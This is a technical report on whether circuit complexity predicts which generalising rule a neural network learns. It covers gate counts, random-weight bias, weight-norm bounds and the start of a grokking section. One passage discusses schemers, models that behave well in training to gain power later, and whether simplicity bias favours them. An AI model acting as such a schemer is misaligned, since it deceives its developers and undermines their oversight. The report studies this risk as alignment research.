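# Circuit complexity as a predictor of which generalising solution a neural network learns

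## Several rules can fit the same data, and circuit size might decide between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of example inputs. The examples rarely include every input the network will meet later, and usually several rules give the right answers on all the examples but disagree on other inputs. A trained network computes only one rule. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it learn that rule rather than another that fits the examples equally well.

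Circuit complexity, a measure from theoretical computer science, might describe that bias. The circuit complexity of a function is the number of gates in the smallest logic circuit that computes it. One hypothesis is that training tends to find the rule with the lowest circuit complexity among those that fit the training data. If this is right, anyone who can work out the circuit complexity of each rule can predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs before testing it.

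### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected network, each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer.

The training loss measures how far a network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this using a small random batch of examples at each step. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps the loss down.

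Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each position, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at other positions, and returns an average of the "values" at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are ordinary layers of neurons that process each position separately.

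A network can reach a low training loss in very different ways. A memorising solution stores the training answers one by one and fails on new inputs. A generalising solution implements a rule that gives systematic answers on new inputs, though two generalising solutions can disagree on those inputs. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on what trained networks compute, describes a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 (addition that wraps round to zero at 113) from a fraction of the possible pairs. Early in training it used something like a lookup table, and later it used a trigonometric algorithm that fitted the training pairs equally well.

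### Sixteen rules for four examples

Three input bits are enough to show the problem. Let the bits be a, b and c, so that 101 means a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. Suppose the training set contains only four of the eight possible inputs, those in which b and c are equal, with the answers 000 → 0, 011 → 0, 100 → 1 and 111 → 1.

"Copy the first bit" fits these examples, and so does parity, the rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of the three bits are ones. When b and c are equal, they contribute either zero or two ones, so the parity depends only on a. In the inputs left out of training (001, 010, 101 and 110), b and c contribute exactly one, so copying and parity always give opposite answers. Inputs of a kind missing from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and the two rules differ only on these.

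A rule can answer 0 or 1 on each of the four missing inputs and still fit the training data, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules fit, including copying and parity. Longer training on the same four examples does not reduce that number. One of the other 14 rules is "a AND (b equals c)", which pure memorisation would produce if a table stored the four training answers and gave 0 for every other input.

Real problems have the same structure with much larger numbers. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) compares a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, with a network of 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The polynomial has about 450,000 spare degrees of freedom, so we should expect it to do very badly on new points, but the network does well on new images. Skalse notes that the network can often fit randomly labelled test images along with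 the training images. It can therefore express rules that fit the training data and do badly on new images, but training usually does not find them.

### Counting gates

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that computes a function of bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when its two inputs differ. A NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

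Copying needs no gates, because a wire can connect a directly to the output. Parity needs two XOR gates, one to combine a and b and another to combine the result with c. If only AND and OR gates are allowed, and negation isn't counted, each XOR becomes (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which uses three gates. Parity then needs six gates, and its depth rises from two to four.

Six gates is also the minimum. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025) state in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that parity on n bits needs exactly 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates, and they show that every optimal circuit is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each computing XOR or its negation. Schnorr proved the lower bound, and *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) works through his proof in full.

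The method, gate elimination, fixes one input bit at a constant and deletes the gates that this makes unnecessary. For example, an AND gate with a constant 0 among its inputs always outputs 0, so it can be deleted. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* explains that some choice of bit and constant always removes at least three AND or OR gates from a parity circuit. The remaining circuit must compute the parity of the other bits, or its negation, so the step can be repeated until one bit is left, removing at least 3(n − 1) gates in total.

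Circuit size therefore depends on which gates are allowed and which are counted. Carmosino and colleagues use two measures, one that counts only AND and OR gates and one that also counts NOT gates. The construction above has eight gates under the second measure. Such differences mostly don't matter when studying how size grows with n, because they change the result by a small constant factor, but they can change the order in which particular rules rank. The table below shows five of the sixteen rules, and neither of its gate counts includes negations. The majority rule outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and NOT c are 1.

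| Rule | Answers on 001, 010, 101, 110 | Gates if XOR is allowed | Gates with AND and OR only | Terms in shortest DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a OR (c AND NOT b) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a AND (b equals c) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Majority of a, b, NOT c | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Parity | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Copying needs the fewest gates whichever types are allowed, so the hypothesis makes the same prediction in each case, although parity and majority swap places in the ranking. The choice of gates can also change which rule is smallest. Adding the training example 001 → 1 rules out copying and leaves eight rules. If XOR gates are available, four of the eight, including parity, tie for smallest at two gates. With AND and OR only, the single smallest rule is "a OR (c AND NOT b)", and parity needs three times as many gates.

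The last column of the table uses disjunctive normal form (DNF), which writes a function as an OR of terms, each term being an AND of input bits or their negations. Copying has the one-term form "a". Parity needs four terms, one for each input on which it outputs 1:

(a AND NOT b AND NOT c) OR (NOT a AND b AND NOT c) OR (NOT a AND NOT b AND c) OR (a AND b AND c)

The shortest DNF of parity on n bits has 2^(n−1) terms, because a term that leaves out a bit outputs 1 on pairs of inputs that differ only in that bit, and such inputs have opposite parity. For ten bits that is 512 terms, compared with 27 AND and OR gates in an ordinary circuit. The difference comes from the limit on depth, since a DNF is a circuit with only two levels of gates, each of which accepts any number of inputs.

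Formula size is another variant. A circuit can send one gate's output to several others, whereas a formula has to repeat the expression each time, so the six-gate circuit for parity becomes a formula with nine connectives. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, define Boolean complexity as the number of two-input connectives in the shortest formula. They remark that the common variants tend to give similar values for a given function. That may well hold on average, though two of the measures differ considerably for parity.

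Beyond such small cases, circuit complexity is very hard to determine. Shannon proved in 1949, by a counting argument, that almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, which is not much better than a lookup table. Rules with small circuits are therefore rare, and a learner that regularly finds them has a strong bias. Much less is known about specific functions. Carmosino and colleagues list six families of functions with proven lower bounds for AND, OR and NOT circuits, and parity is the only one whose exact minimum size has been established. Nobody knows whether finding the minimum size from a function's full table of answers is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly). No one can calculate the circuit complexity of what a language model does, so tests of the hypothesis have to use toy functions or a proxy for the true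 minimum.

### Logic gates and parts of trained networks

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use the word "circuit" differently, to mean the part of a network that carries out a given computation. This report calls that a learned circuit. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an example from an image classifier, in which a neuron that responds to dog heads takes its input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The essay compares this to a Boolean circuit, since both build something complicated out of small reusable steps. But a gate combines one or two bits, while a neuron can add up hundreds of real numbers with different weights, and a count of gates doesn't convert at a fixed rate into a count of neurons or connections.

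A function's circuit complexity is the size of the smallest circuit that can compute it with a given set of gates. The circuit that a particular network learns for that function can be far larger. For example, the expression (a XOR b) XOR b has two gates but always equals a. A network could copy the first bit this way, and its outputs alone would not be enough to detect this.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measure circuits inside transformers that they trained on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They define a node as a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An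 edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes, and they report circuit size as the number of edges.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they pruned the network by giving every node a switch. Turning a switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to lower a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful slope, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a target task loss, 0.15 unless they state otherwise.

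The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers its type. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value to copy the right type to the position where the string ends. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment across their tasks, removing only the circuits' nodes, and performance dropped severely.

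Gao and colleagues also pruned ordinary dense transformers whose training loss was similar to that of the sparse models, and the resulting circuits were roughly 16 times larger for the same target loss. Both kinds of model solve the same tasks, so the tasks' circuit complexity can hardly explain the gap, which reflects how each network solves them. The comparison also does not test whether training favours small circuits, because the researchers imposed the sparsity. The dense models trained without that constraint and ended up with larger circuits.

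One of the circuits has the same problem as the three-bit example. A model had to decide whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. Its circuit, which has seven nodes and four edges in the researchers' simplified diagram, averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. On short lists this gives the same answer as counting nesting depth. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long list would dilute the average, and the unpruned model did close only one bracket on long nested lists. Such lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

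The size of a pruned circuit is a rough measurement. The researchers say their algorithm often leaves in useless nodes, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. A stricter target loss also gives a larger circuit. They consider freezing nodes at their average an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the network. In a study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) note wider concerns about whether such search methods scale and give faithful results. A pruned circuit is best read as an upper estimate of what the network uses for the task, given one definition of a node.

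### Skalse's conjecture and the reply to it

Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation at Oxford and co-written the 2019 paper on Boolean functions, first stated explicitly that circuit size decides between rules in a post of November 2023. Earlier experiments had found that networks with randomly drawn weights tend to compute simple functions, but this held for many measures of complexity and did not show which measure best describes the bias. Skalse expected fully connected networks to be "biased towards functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, or something very close to that". He offered no proof or experiment. He listed the claim as one that needed verifying, together with similar results for other architectures, because it would make it easier to reason about what networks are likely to learn and how they behave out of distribution.

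Commenters under the post objected to measuring a function's simplicity without considering the network. One said that the length of the shortest program for a function, which doesn't depend on any network, differs from how hard it is for a given model to represent the function with its weights and refine it during a search. Another argued that we should understand a network's bias relative to its weights.

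The case for this view is that gradient descent works from one setting of the weights and the slope of the loss around it, without comparing all the circuits that compute a function. Two networks can compute the same function and still change differently at the next training step, because their weights differ. The existence of a tiny circuit does not help if no sequence of small improvements leads to it, or if the architecture cannot hold it. For example, a perceptron, which is a single neuron with a threshold, cannot compute the XOR of two bits under any setting of its weights, let alone the parity of three. It can compute the majority rule from the table by checking whether a + b + (1 − c) is at least 2. Parity therefore needs more threshold neurons than majority, even though its circuit is half the size when XOR gates are available.

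Skalse accepted that the two notions can differ, and had built a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials up to degree four, in which the region around a more complicated solution has more directions that leave the function unchanged. He concluded instead that predicting how a learner generalises requires knowing which functions its weight settings produce, so a theory that leaves out this map from weights to functions cannot make the prediction. The positions seem closer than the exchange suggests, because a network's outputs on new inputs are a property of its function, but which function training reaches depends on the implementations within its reach. The reply does not refute the conjecture, but it adds the condition that the relevant size is that of the smallest implementation a given architecture can hold and training can find. A count of AND and OR gates is at best an approximation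 to that size.

### What hangs on the word "simple"

The question matters in practice because developers choose among models largely by how they behave in training and testing. Two models that give the same answers there can act differently on new kinds of input, as copying and parity do. The concern is greatest for models that pursue goals. A model may behave well in training because it has the goal its developers intended, or because it has some other goal that good behaviour serves for now. Researchers call the second kind of model a schemer if it behaves well in order to gain power later. Some arguments for expecting schemers rest on simplicity: a great many goals would give a model reason to scheme, and some of them are probably very simple, so training with a bias towards simplicity might produce a model with one of those goals.

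In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are "often problematically vague" about which notion of simplicity they mean and in what sense SGD selects for it. He separates three notions. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when written as a program in a language such as Python. It depends on the language, much as circuit size depends on the gate set. Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm, which is close to the size of a learned circuit. Trivial simplicity means only that a hypothesis is more probable at the outset, so "training favours simple solutions" becomes true by definition and predicts nothing. Circuit size avoids this problem because one can count gates before training, so a prediction based on the count can turn out to be wrong.

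Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity, because weights are a resource that SGD demonstrably has to manage. An algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more free to improve performance in other ways, and he finds this the most compelling reason to expect any selection for simplicity. He doubts that the effect is large for goals, however. A capable model needs to represent concepts such as honesty or reward anyway, so a goal only requires the extra weights needed to point to an existing concept. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one weight per bit, a schemer's simplest goal would save at most about 50 weights compared with a goal that needs the average number, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. Carlsmith expects the details of this estimate to be tricky and does not rely on it heavily,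 but it shows that a simplicity bias could exist and still be too weak to decide between two particular goals.

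## How circuit size is linked to a network's weights

Gradient descent updates a network's weights without measuring circuit size. If training favours rules with small circuits, circuit size must be tied to some property of the weights that affects training. Researchers have proposed two such properties. One is the share of all weight settings that compute a given rule, since a search is more likely to find a rule that many settings compute. The other is how small the weights can be while the network still computes the rule, since weight decay pushes weights towards zero.

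### Drawing weights at random

A network's architecture determines which function each setting of its weights computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function. To estimate how many, one draws the weights at random, runs the network on every possible input, records the outputs as a string of bits, and repeats. The probability P(f) is the fraction of draws that produce the function f.

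Suppose a perceptron with two input bits, a and b, outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b is positive and 0 otherwise, and we draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. With probability 1/4 both weights are positive and the perceptron computes "a OR b", and with probability 1/4 both are negative and it always outputs 0. If only w₁ is positive, the perceptron computes "copy a" when w₁ is larger in absolute value and "a AND NOT b" when w₂ is, each with probability 1/8. If only w₂ is positive, it computes "copy b" or "b AND NOT a", again with probability 1/8 each. In this tiny network, a rule's share of the weight settings therefore does not follow its gate count, since OR is twice as probable as copying a even though OR needs a gate and copying needs none.

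For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of the function's string of answers, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the string on a fixed universal computer. No algorithm can compute this length exactly for every string, so the researchers used Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans the string from left to right and counts new patterns. The constants a and b depend on the network and the method of estimating K, but not on f.

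For a network with seven inputs, the fitted values are a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. A particular function of complexity 50 then has a probability of at most 2^(−19), or about one in 524,000, so we would expect it at most about 190 times in 100 million draws. At complexity 100 the limit is 2^(−38), or about one in 275 billion, so a particular function is unlikely to appear even once in that many draws.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. An architecture takes few bits to describe. Given that description, a code that assigns short codewords to frequent functions can specify a function f in about log₂(1/P(f)) more bits, where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f. A function that random weights produce often must therefore have a short description, but a function with a short description can still be rare.

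Little in this reasoning is specific to neural networks. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other cases where the same pattern appears, including protein and RNA shapes, models of financial time series and systems of differential equations. Mingard and colleagues (2019) treat this generality as a weakness, because a bound that depends mainly on f may miss differences between architectures. They also note that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only at large values. The bound also does not explain why networks are biased at all, since it would hold even for a network that produced every function with the same tiny probability.

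### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues found experimental evidence of an actual bias in a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can apparently compute nearly all of them, since it perfectly fitted each of 1,000 randomly chosen functions when trained on it. If all functions were equally likely, 100 million random draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In the experiment, some functions were orders of magnitude more likely than under a uniform distribution, and the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

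They then trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and compared it with an "unbiased learner", which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data. When the target function was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner did and made fewer errors on the other 64 inputs. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex and disappeared for targets close to the maximum complexity.

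Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that one kind of bias exists. Their measure is entropy, which depends only on the fraction p of inputs on which a function outputs 1:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a Boolean function is 0 if the function is constant and 1 if it outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs. Suppose a perceptron has n inputs, no threshold term, and weights drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. The number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. This is because, for any fixed absolute sizes of the weights, the 2^n sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different count. With two inputs, the four sign patterns give counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

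This makes each low-entropy function more likely, because there are so few of them. Only one function outputs 1 on no inputs, so it has the full 2^(−n) probability for that count, while the same probability is divided among the many functions that output 1 on about half of the inputs.

A function's entropy also limits its formula length, the number of two-input connectives in the shortest formula for it. If a function outputs 1 on T inputs, its formula length is less than 2n times the smaller of T and 2^n − T, because a formula can list the inputs that give the rarer output. With seven inputs, at least 7% of random perceptrons therefore compute a function with a formula length below 64. Mingard and colleagues estimate the corresponding share among all Boolean functions at about 2^(−64). The perceptron therefore favours short formulas, but the proof only covers those that are short because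 one output is rare. Among functions with the same T, Mingard and colleagues also observed a preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but its strength varied with the distribution of the weights.

The measures agree well on average. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same correlation with probability when they replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with entropy, the length of the shortest Boolean expression, or either of two other measures. But a correlation across thousands of functions is weak evidence about any particular pair of rules. For example, copying and parity each output 1 on half of the inputs, so both have an entropy of 1, and a preference for low entropy would not favour either one.

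### There are far more complex functions than simple ones

Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random network may still be more likely to compute a complex function. There are far more complex functions, so their total probability may be higher.

Whether they do depends on how fast probability falls as complexity rises. Suppose that about 2^K functions have complexity K, as counting arguments suggest, and that each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK). Together they have a probability proportional to 2^((1−a)K). If a is exactly 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. If a is 0.9, the functions of complexity 100 are together 512 times as likely as those of complexity 10, although each one is 2^81 times less likely. (The earlier value of 0.38 is not comparable, because it came from fitting an upper limit and depends on the scale of the Lempel-Ziv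 estimate.)

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) by varying the strength of the bias. They again used seven-bit functions, 100 million draws and Lempel-Ziv complexity, but with a ten-layer network whose neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. They drew the weights from a bell curve and increased its width, σw, from 1 to 8. Wide distributions put such a network into a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

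At σw = 1, the probability of getting a function of complexity K was nearly the same for every K, because the bias towards individual simple functions almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of complex ones. At σw = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the random networks mostly computed them. When trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, the σw = 8 network usually settled on a function more complex than the target and generalised much worse on simple targets. The σw = 1 network most often settled on a function simpler than the target.

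So the objection is correct, and even the strongly biased network shows no overall preference for low complexity before it has seen data. Training data change this by ruling out most of the many complex functions, while a simple target always fits the data. A function that is wrong on half of all inputs has a 2^(−64) chance of agreeing with 64 random training examples, while one that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a chance of about 4%.

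This explanation does not apply to the three-bit example. Copying and parity fit the training data equally well there, so only their prior probabilities P(f) can favour one over the other. The seven-bit experiments used random subsets of the inputs for training, so they tested ordinary generalisation rather than behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

### Does training sample functions as random drawing does?

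We can learn about trained networks from random draws of weights only if gradient descent reaches functions in roughly the same proportions as random drawing. The ideal comparison would be to draw weights at random, keep only the draws that fit the training data, and see which functions remain. This is too slow for all but the easiest tasks, so researchers approximate it.

In the *Nature Communications* paper, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained functions by multiplying the probability of each complexity level K under random weights by (1 − ε)^m. Here m is the number of training examples and ε is the error rate of the most accurate functions at that level. They trained 1,000 networks with different random starting weights and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for three target functions and several training set sizes, at both σw = 1 and σw = 8. Mingard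 and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the two ways of choosing a function agreed to a first approximation across many datasets and architectures.

If the match is real, any preference trained networks have for simple functions would come mostly from the architecture and the shape of its weight space, and gradient descent would add little to it.

I would expect the match to be weakest where the circuit hypothesis needs it most, but the published evidence does not settle the matter.

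The comparison grouped functions by complexity, so it shows that training produces functions of roughly the predicted complexity, but not that it produces the predicted function among those of similar complexity. The researchers also used a variant of SGD, which Valle Pérez and colleagues had adopted because plain SGD had difficulty fitting complex targets perfectly. Mingard and colleagues think the optimiser adds useful biases of its own, particularly in large models, which learn new internal features during training.

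### The bias depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked whether all neural networks prefer simple functions. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of input points and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways. The first measure is how much of the pattern comes from high-frequency waves, the second is how much comes from high-order polynomials, and the third is how well the pattern compresses with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm. The three measures correlated closely.

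Networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, computed simple functions in almost every draw, regardless of depth or weight size. Close relatives of ReLU behaved similarly. With tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger, which is consistent with the chaotic regime in the seven-bit experiments. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. The number of neurons per layer had no effect.

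Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from particular components and that networks can be built to favour almost any level of complexity. The complexity a network favoured at random weights also correlated strongly with the complexity of its function after training. In transformers, attention pushes towards complexity by multiplying signals, while residual connections and layer normalisation push against it. The transformers in the study produced sequences of low complexity when their weights were random. Other work describes the bias of random transformers in terms of sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the output when flipped one at a time.

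None of these measures counts gates. The experiments support the view that networks are biased towards smooth, compressible functions. Such functions often have small circuits, but parity also has a small circuit and is not smooth.

### The smallest weights that compute a rule

The second proposed link is between circuit size and the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights. In some networks, the norm alone doesn't measure complexity. For example, halving every weight of a perceptron without a threshold term doesn't change its function, so any function it can compute can be computed with an arbitrarily small norm. The smallest norm needed to compute a function can therefore measure complexity only if something prevents this rescaling.

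*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer network that matches DNF formulas one to one. Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the construction, in which the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each neuron in the first layer represents one term of the formula. It has weight 1 for each plain bit in the term, −1 for each negated bit and 0 for the rest, plus a constant equal to 1 minus the number of positive weights. For the term "a AND NOT b", the neuron computes a − b, which is 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, and otherwise zero or negative. ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The output neuron takes the OR of the terms, and an optional switch can negate the result.

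The square of each weight is 0 or 1, so the sum of squares in the first layer is the number of nonzero weights. This equals the number of literals in the formula, where each appearance of a bit or its negation counts as one literal. The smallest first-layer sum of squares with which such a network can compute a function is therefore the number of literals in the function's shortest DNF. The table applies this to the five rules from the three-bit example.

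| Rule | AND and OR gates | Literals in shortest DNF | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| a OR (c AND NOT b) | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| a AND (b equals c) | 4 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Majority of a, b, NOT c | 4 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Parity | 6 | 12 | 1.00 |

The third rule needs only five literals because the network can represent its negation, which is shorter, and flip the result. DNF length ranks the rules in the same order as gate count, except that it separates two rules that tie on gates. Entropy ranks them differently, and the rule it ranks as simplest is the one a lookup table would produce. Gate and literal counts agree only on the order, though, and soon diverge in size. For example, parity on seven bits needs 18 gates but 448 literals.

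### Weight decay as a penalty on formula length

In this network, weight decay acts approximately as a penalty on DNF length. If P₀(f | S) is the probability of ending up with f after fitting the training set S without weight decay, then with weight decay of strength λ the probability is roughly proportional to

e^(−λL(f)) × P₀(f | S)

where L(f) is the length of the shortest DNF. The approximation assumes that, among all the weight settings that compute f, those with the smallest norm contribute most.

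Gradient descent cannot train weights that take only three values, so Mingard used a random search. The search proposes changes to the weights and is less likely to accept those that raise the training error or the norm. He trained on 16 to 96 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, with the parity of the first k bits as the target. Without weight decay, the network eventually learned the parity of up to four bits, but never did better than chance on six or seven. Weight decay improved test accuracy for up to four bits. With four bits, it led the network to the shortest formula, which has eight terms. Beyond four bits, the shortest formula is so long that weight decay no longer helps.

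He also measured P(f) for the same kind of network with four inputs. Across 100 million draws, functions with short DNFs generally appeared more often, and all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions appeared. Parities were rarer than other functions with the same DNF length, so length alone did not determine a function's share of the weight settings.

Some evidence suggests that gradient descent behaves similarly. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained networks on formulas in which each bit appears at most once. Gradient methods found compact networks whose neurons aligned with the terms of the formula, although many other networks also had zero training error. Weight decay is also part of some explanations of grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after fitting its training data.

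### Circuit size in deep residual networks

In two-layer networks, the norm can only be linked to two-level formulas. Linking it to general circuits requires a deeper network. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) provides such a link for residual networks, which have a residual stream like a transformer's.

Jacot considers functions with real-valued outputs and asks how many AND, OR and NOT gates a circuit needs to approximate such a function within an error ε. He also defines a complexity measure R for the network. In its simplified form, R is the sum over all weights of each weight's absolute value times how strongly that weight affects the output. The rigorous version is more complicated but follows the same idea.

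To convert a network into a circuit, one first prunes the network at random and scales up the remaining weights to compensate. The random errors partly cancel, so about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the total error below ε. A circuit can then simulate the pruned network. To convert circuits into a network, Jacot combines a sequence of increasingly accurate circuits into one residual network whose R is not too large.

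The bounds in the two directions do not match exactly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the optimal size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the bound allows one with a million. This bound helps describe how circuit size grows on hard problems, but it is too loose to rank two rules whose circuits have four and six gates. R also depends partly on how smoothly the output varies with the input, which gate counts do not measure.

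R also differs from the quantity that ordinary weight decay reduces. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent on a suitable version of R approximately finds the smallest circuit, but he has not yet done so. His theorem shows that a measure of weight size can stand in for circuit size, but not that training minimises that measure.

### Program length in looped networks

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a tighter result for a different kind of network and a different measure of simplicity. The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Their context grows by one position at each step, so they have unlimited memory and can run any program. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of a fixed number δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum.

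Constant precision prevents the rescaling trick, because a nonzero weight cannot be smaller than δ. In units of δ, the norm raised to the appropriate power is at least the number of nonzero weights. Let N be the smallest value of this quantity among all looped transformers that compute a function f. The theorem states that

N ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

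One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing useful, and deleting them leaves at most about N neurons. The program lists the remaining nonzero weights, using about log₂ N bits for each one's location and only a few more for its value. It also includes a fixed piece of code that can simulate any looped transformer. The whole program is about N log₂ N bits long, so a network with a small norm always has a short program.

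The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero entries in a large weight matrix. Most entries are zero, so each position carries many bits, and a program of K bits needs only about K/log₂ K nonzero weights. A small set of extra weights steps through the matrix to read out the program, and another fixed set executes it.

The formula describes a limit that networks approach slowly. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in Musat's proof would have about 375,000. A construction with fewer nonzero weights might exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that the formula is accurate at that size. The paper is a preprint, and Musat says that language models helped construct the proofs and that he checked them.

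In looped transformers, the link between circuit size and small weights does not imply a link between circuit size and randomly drawn weights. Musat shows that if one draws the weights of ever larger looped transformers independently from the same distribution, either networks with a small norm almost never occur or almost all the networks never produce any output. He regards this as a partial negative result, since other ways of drawing the weights might still favour short programs.

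### Transformers of fixed depth

An ordinary transformer passes once through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. It cannot repeat a computation by looping, and each layer has its own weights. This matters for the theorem because program length and circuit size differ most when a short program runs for a long time. For example, a program for parity needs only a loop that updates one bit, so its length does not depend on the number of input bits, but the smallest circuit grows with every added bit. A looped network can reuse the same weights for each update, while a fixed-depth network needs enough separate components to process the whole input.

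Only half of Musat's argument holds for fixed-depth, constant-precision networks. Listing such a network's nonzero weights still gives a program, so a small norm still implies a short program. The converse, that a short program implies a small norm, requires a network that can run arbitrary programs. In other networks, a rule with a very short program may require a large norm, or the architecture may be unable to represent it at any norm. Musat limits his claim to networks that can run any program and refers readers to Jacot and to the Oxford work on DNFs for other architectures.

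A transformer that writes out intermediate steps before answering is an exception. It reads its own output back in, which works as a kind of loop, and earlier proofs show that such a model can run any program even with constant-precision weights. Musat expects his result to hold for most architectures of this kind. Minimum norm might correspond to program length when a model writes out intermediate steps, and to something closer to circuit size when it answers in a single pass.

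Both versions describe the smallest-norm network that computes a given rule. Neither Musat nor Jacot proves that training, which moves in small steps from the starting weights, finds that network.

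## Weight decay and circuit efficiency in grokking

Small transformers trained on arithmetic let researchers watch a network move from one solution to another that fits the training data equally well. The network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, and its accuracy on new examples rises suddenly much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named this delayed rise in *Grokking*. They also found that networks with smaller training sets need more training before the rise. Training accuracy is already perfect when the change happens, so something else must cause it, and one candidate is weight decay.

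### Addition modulo 113

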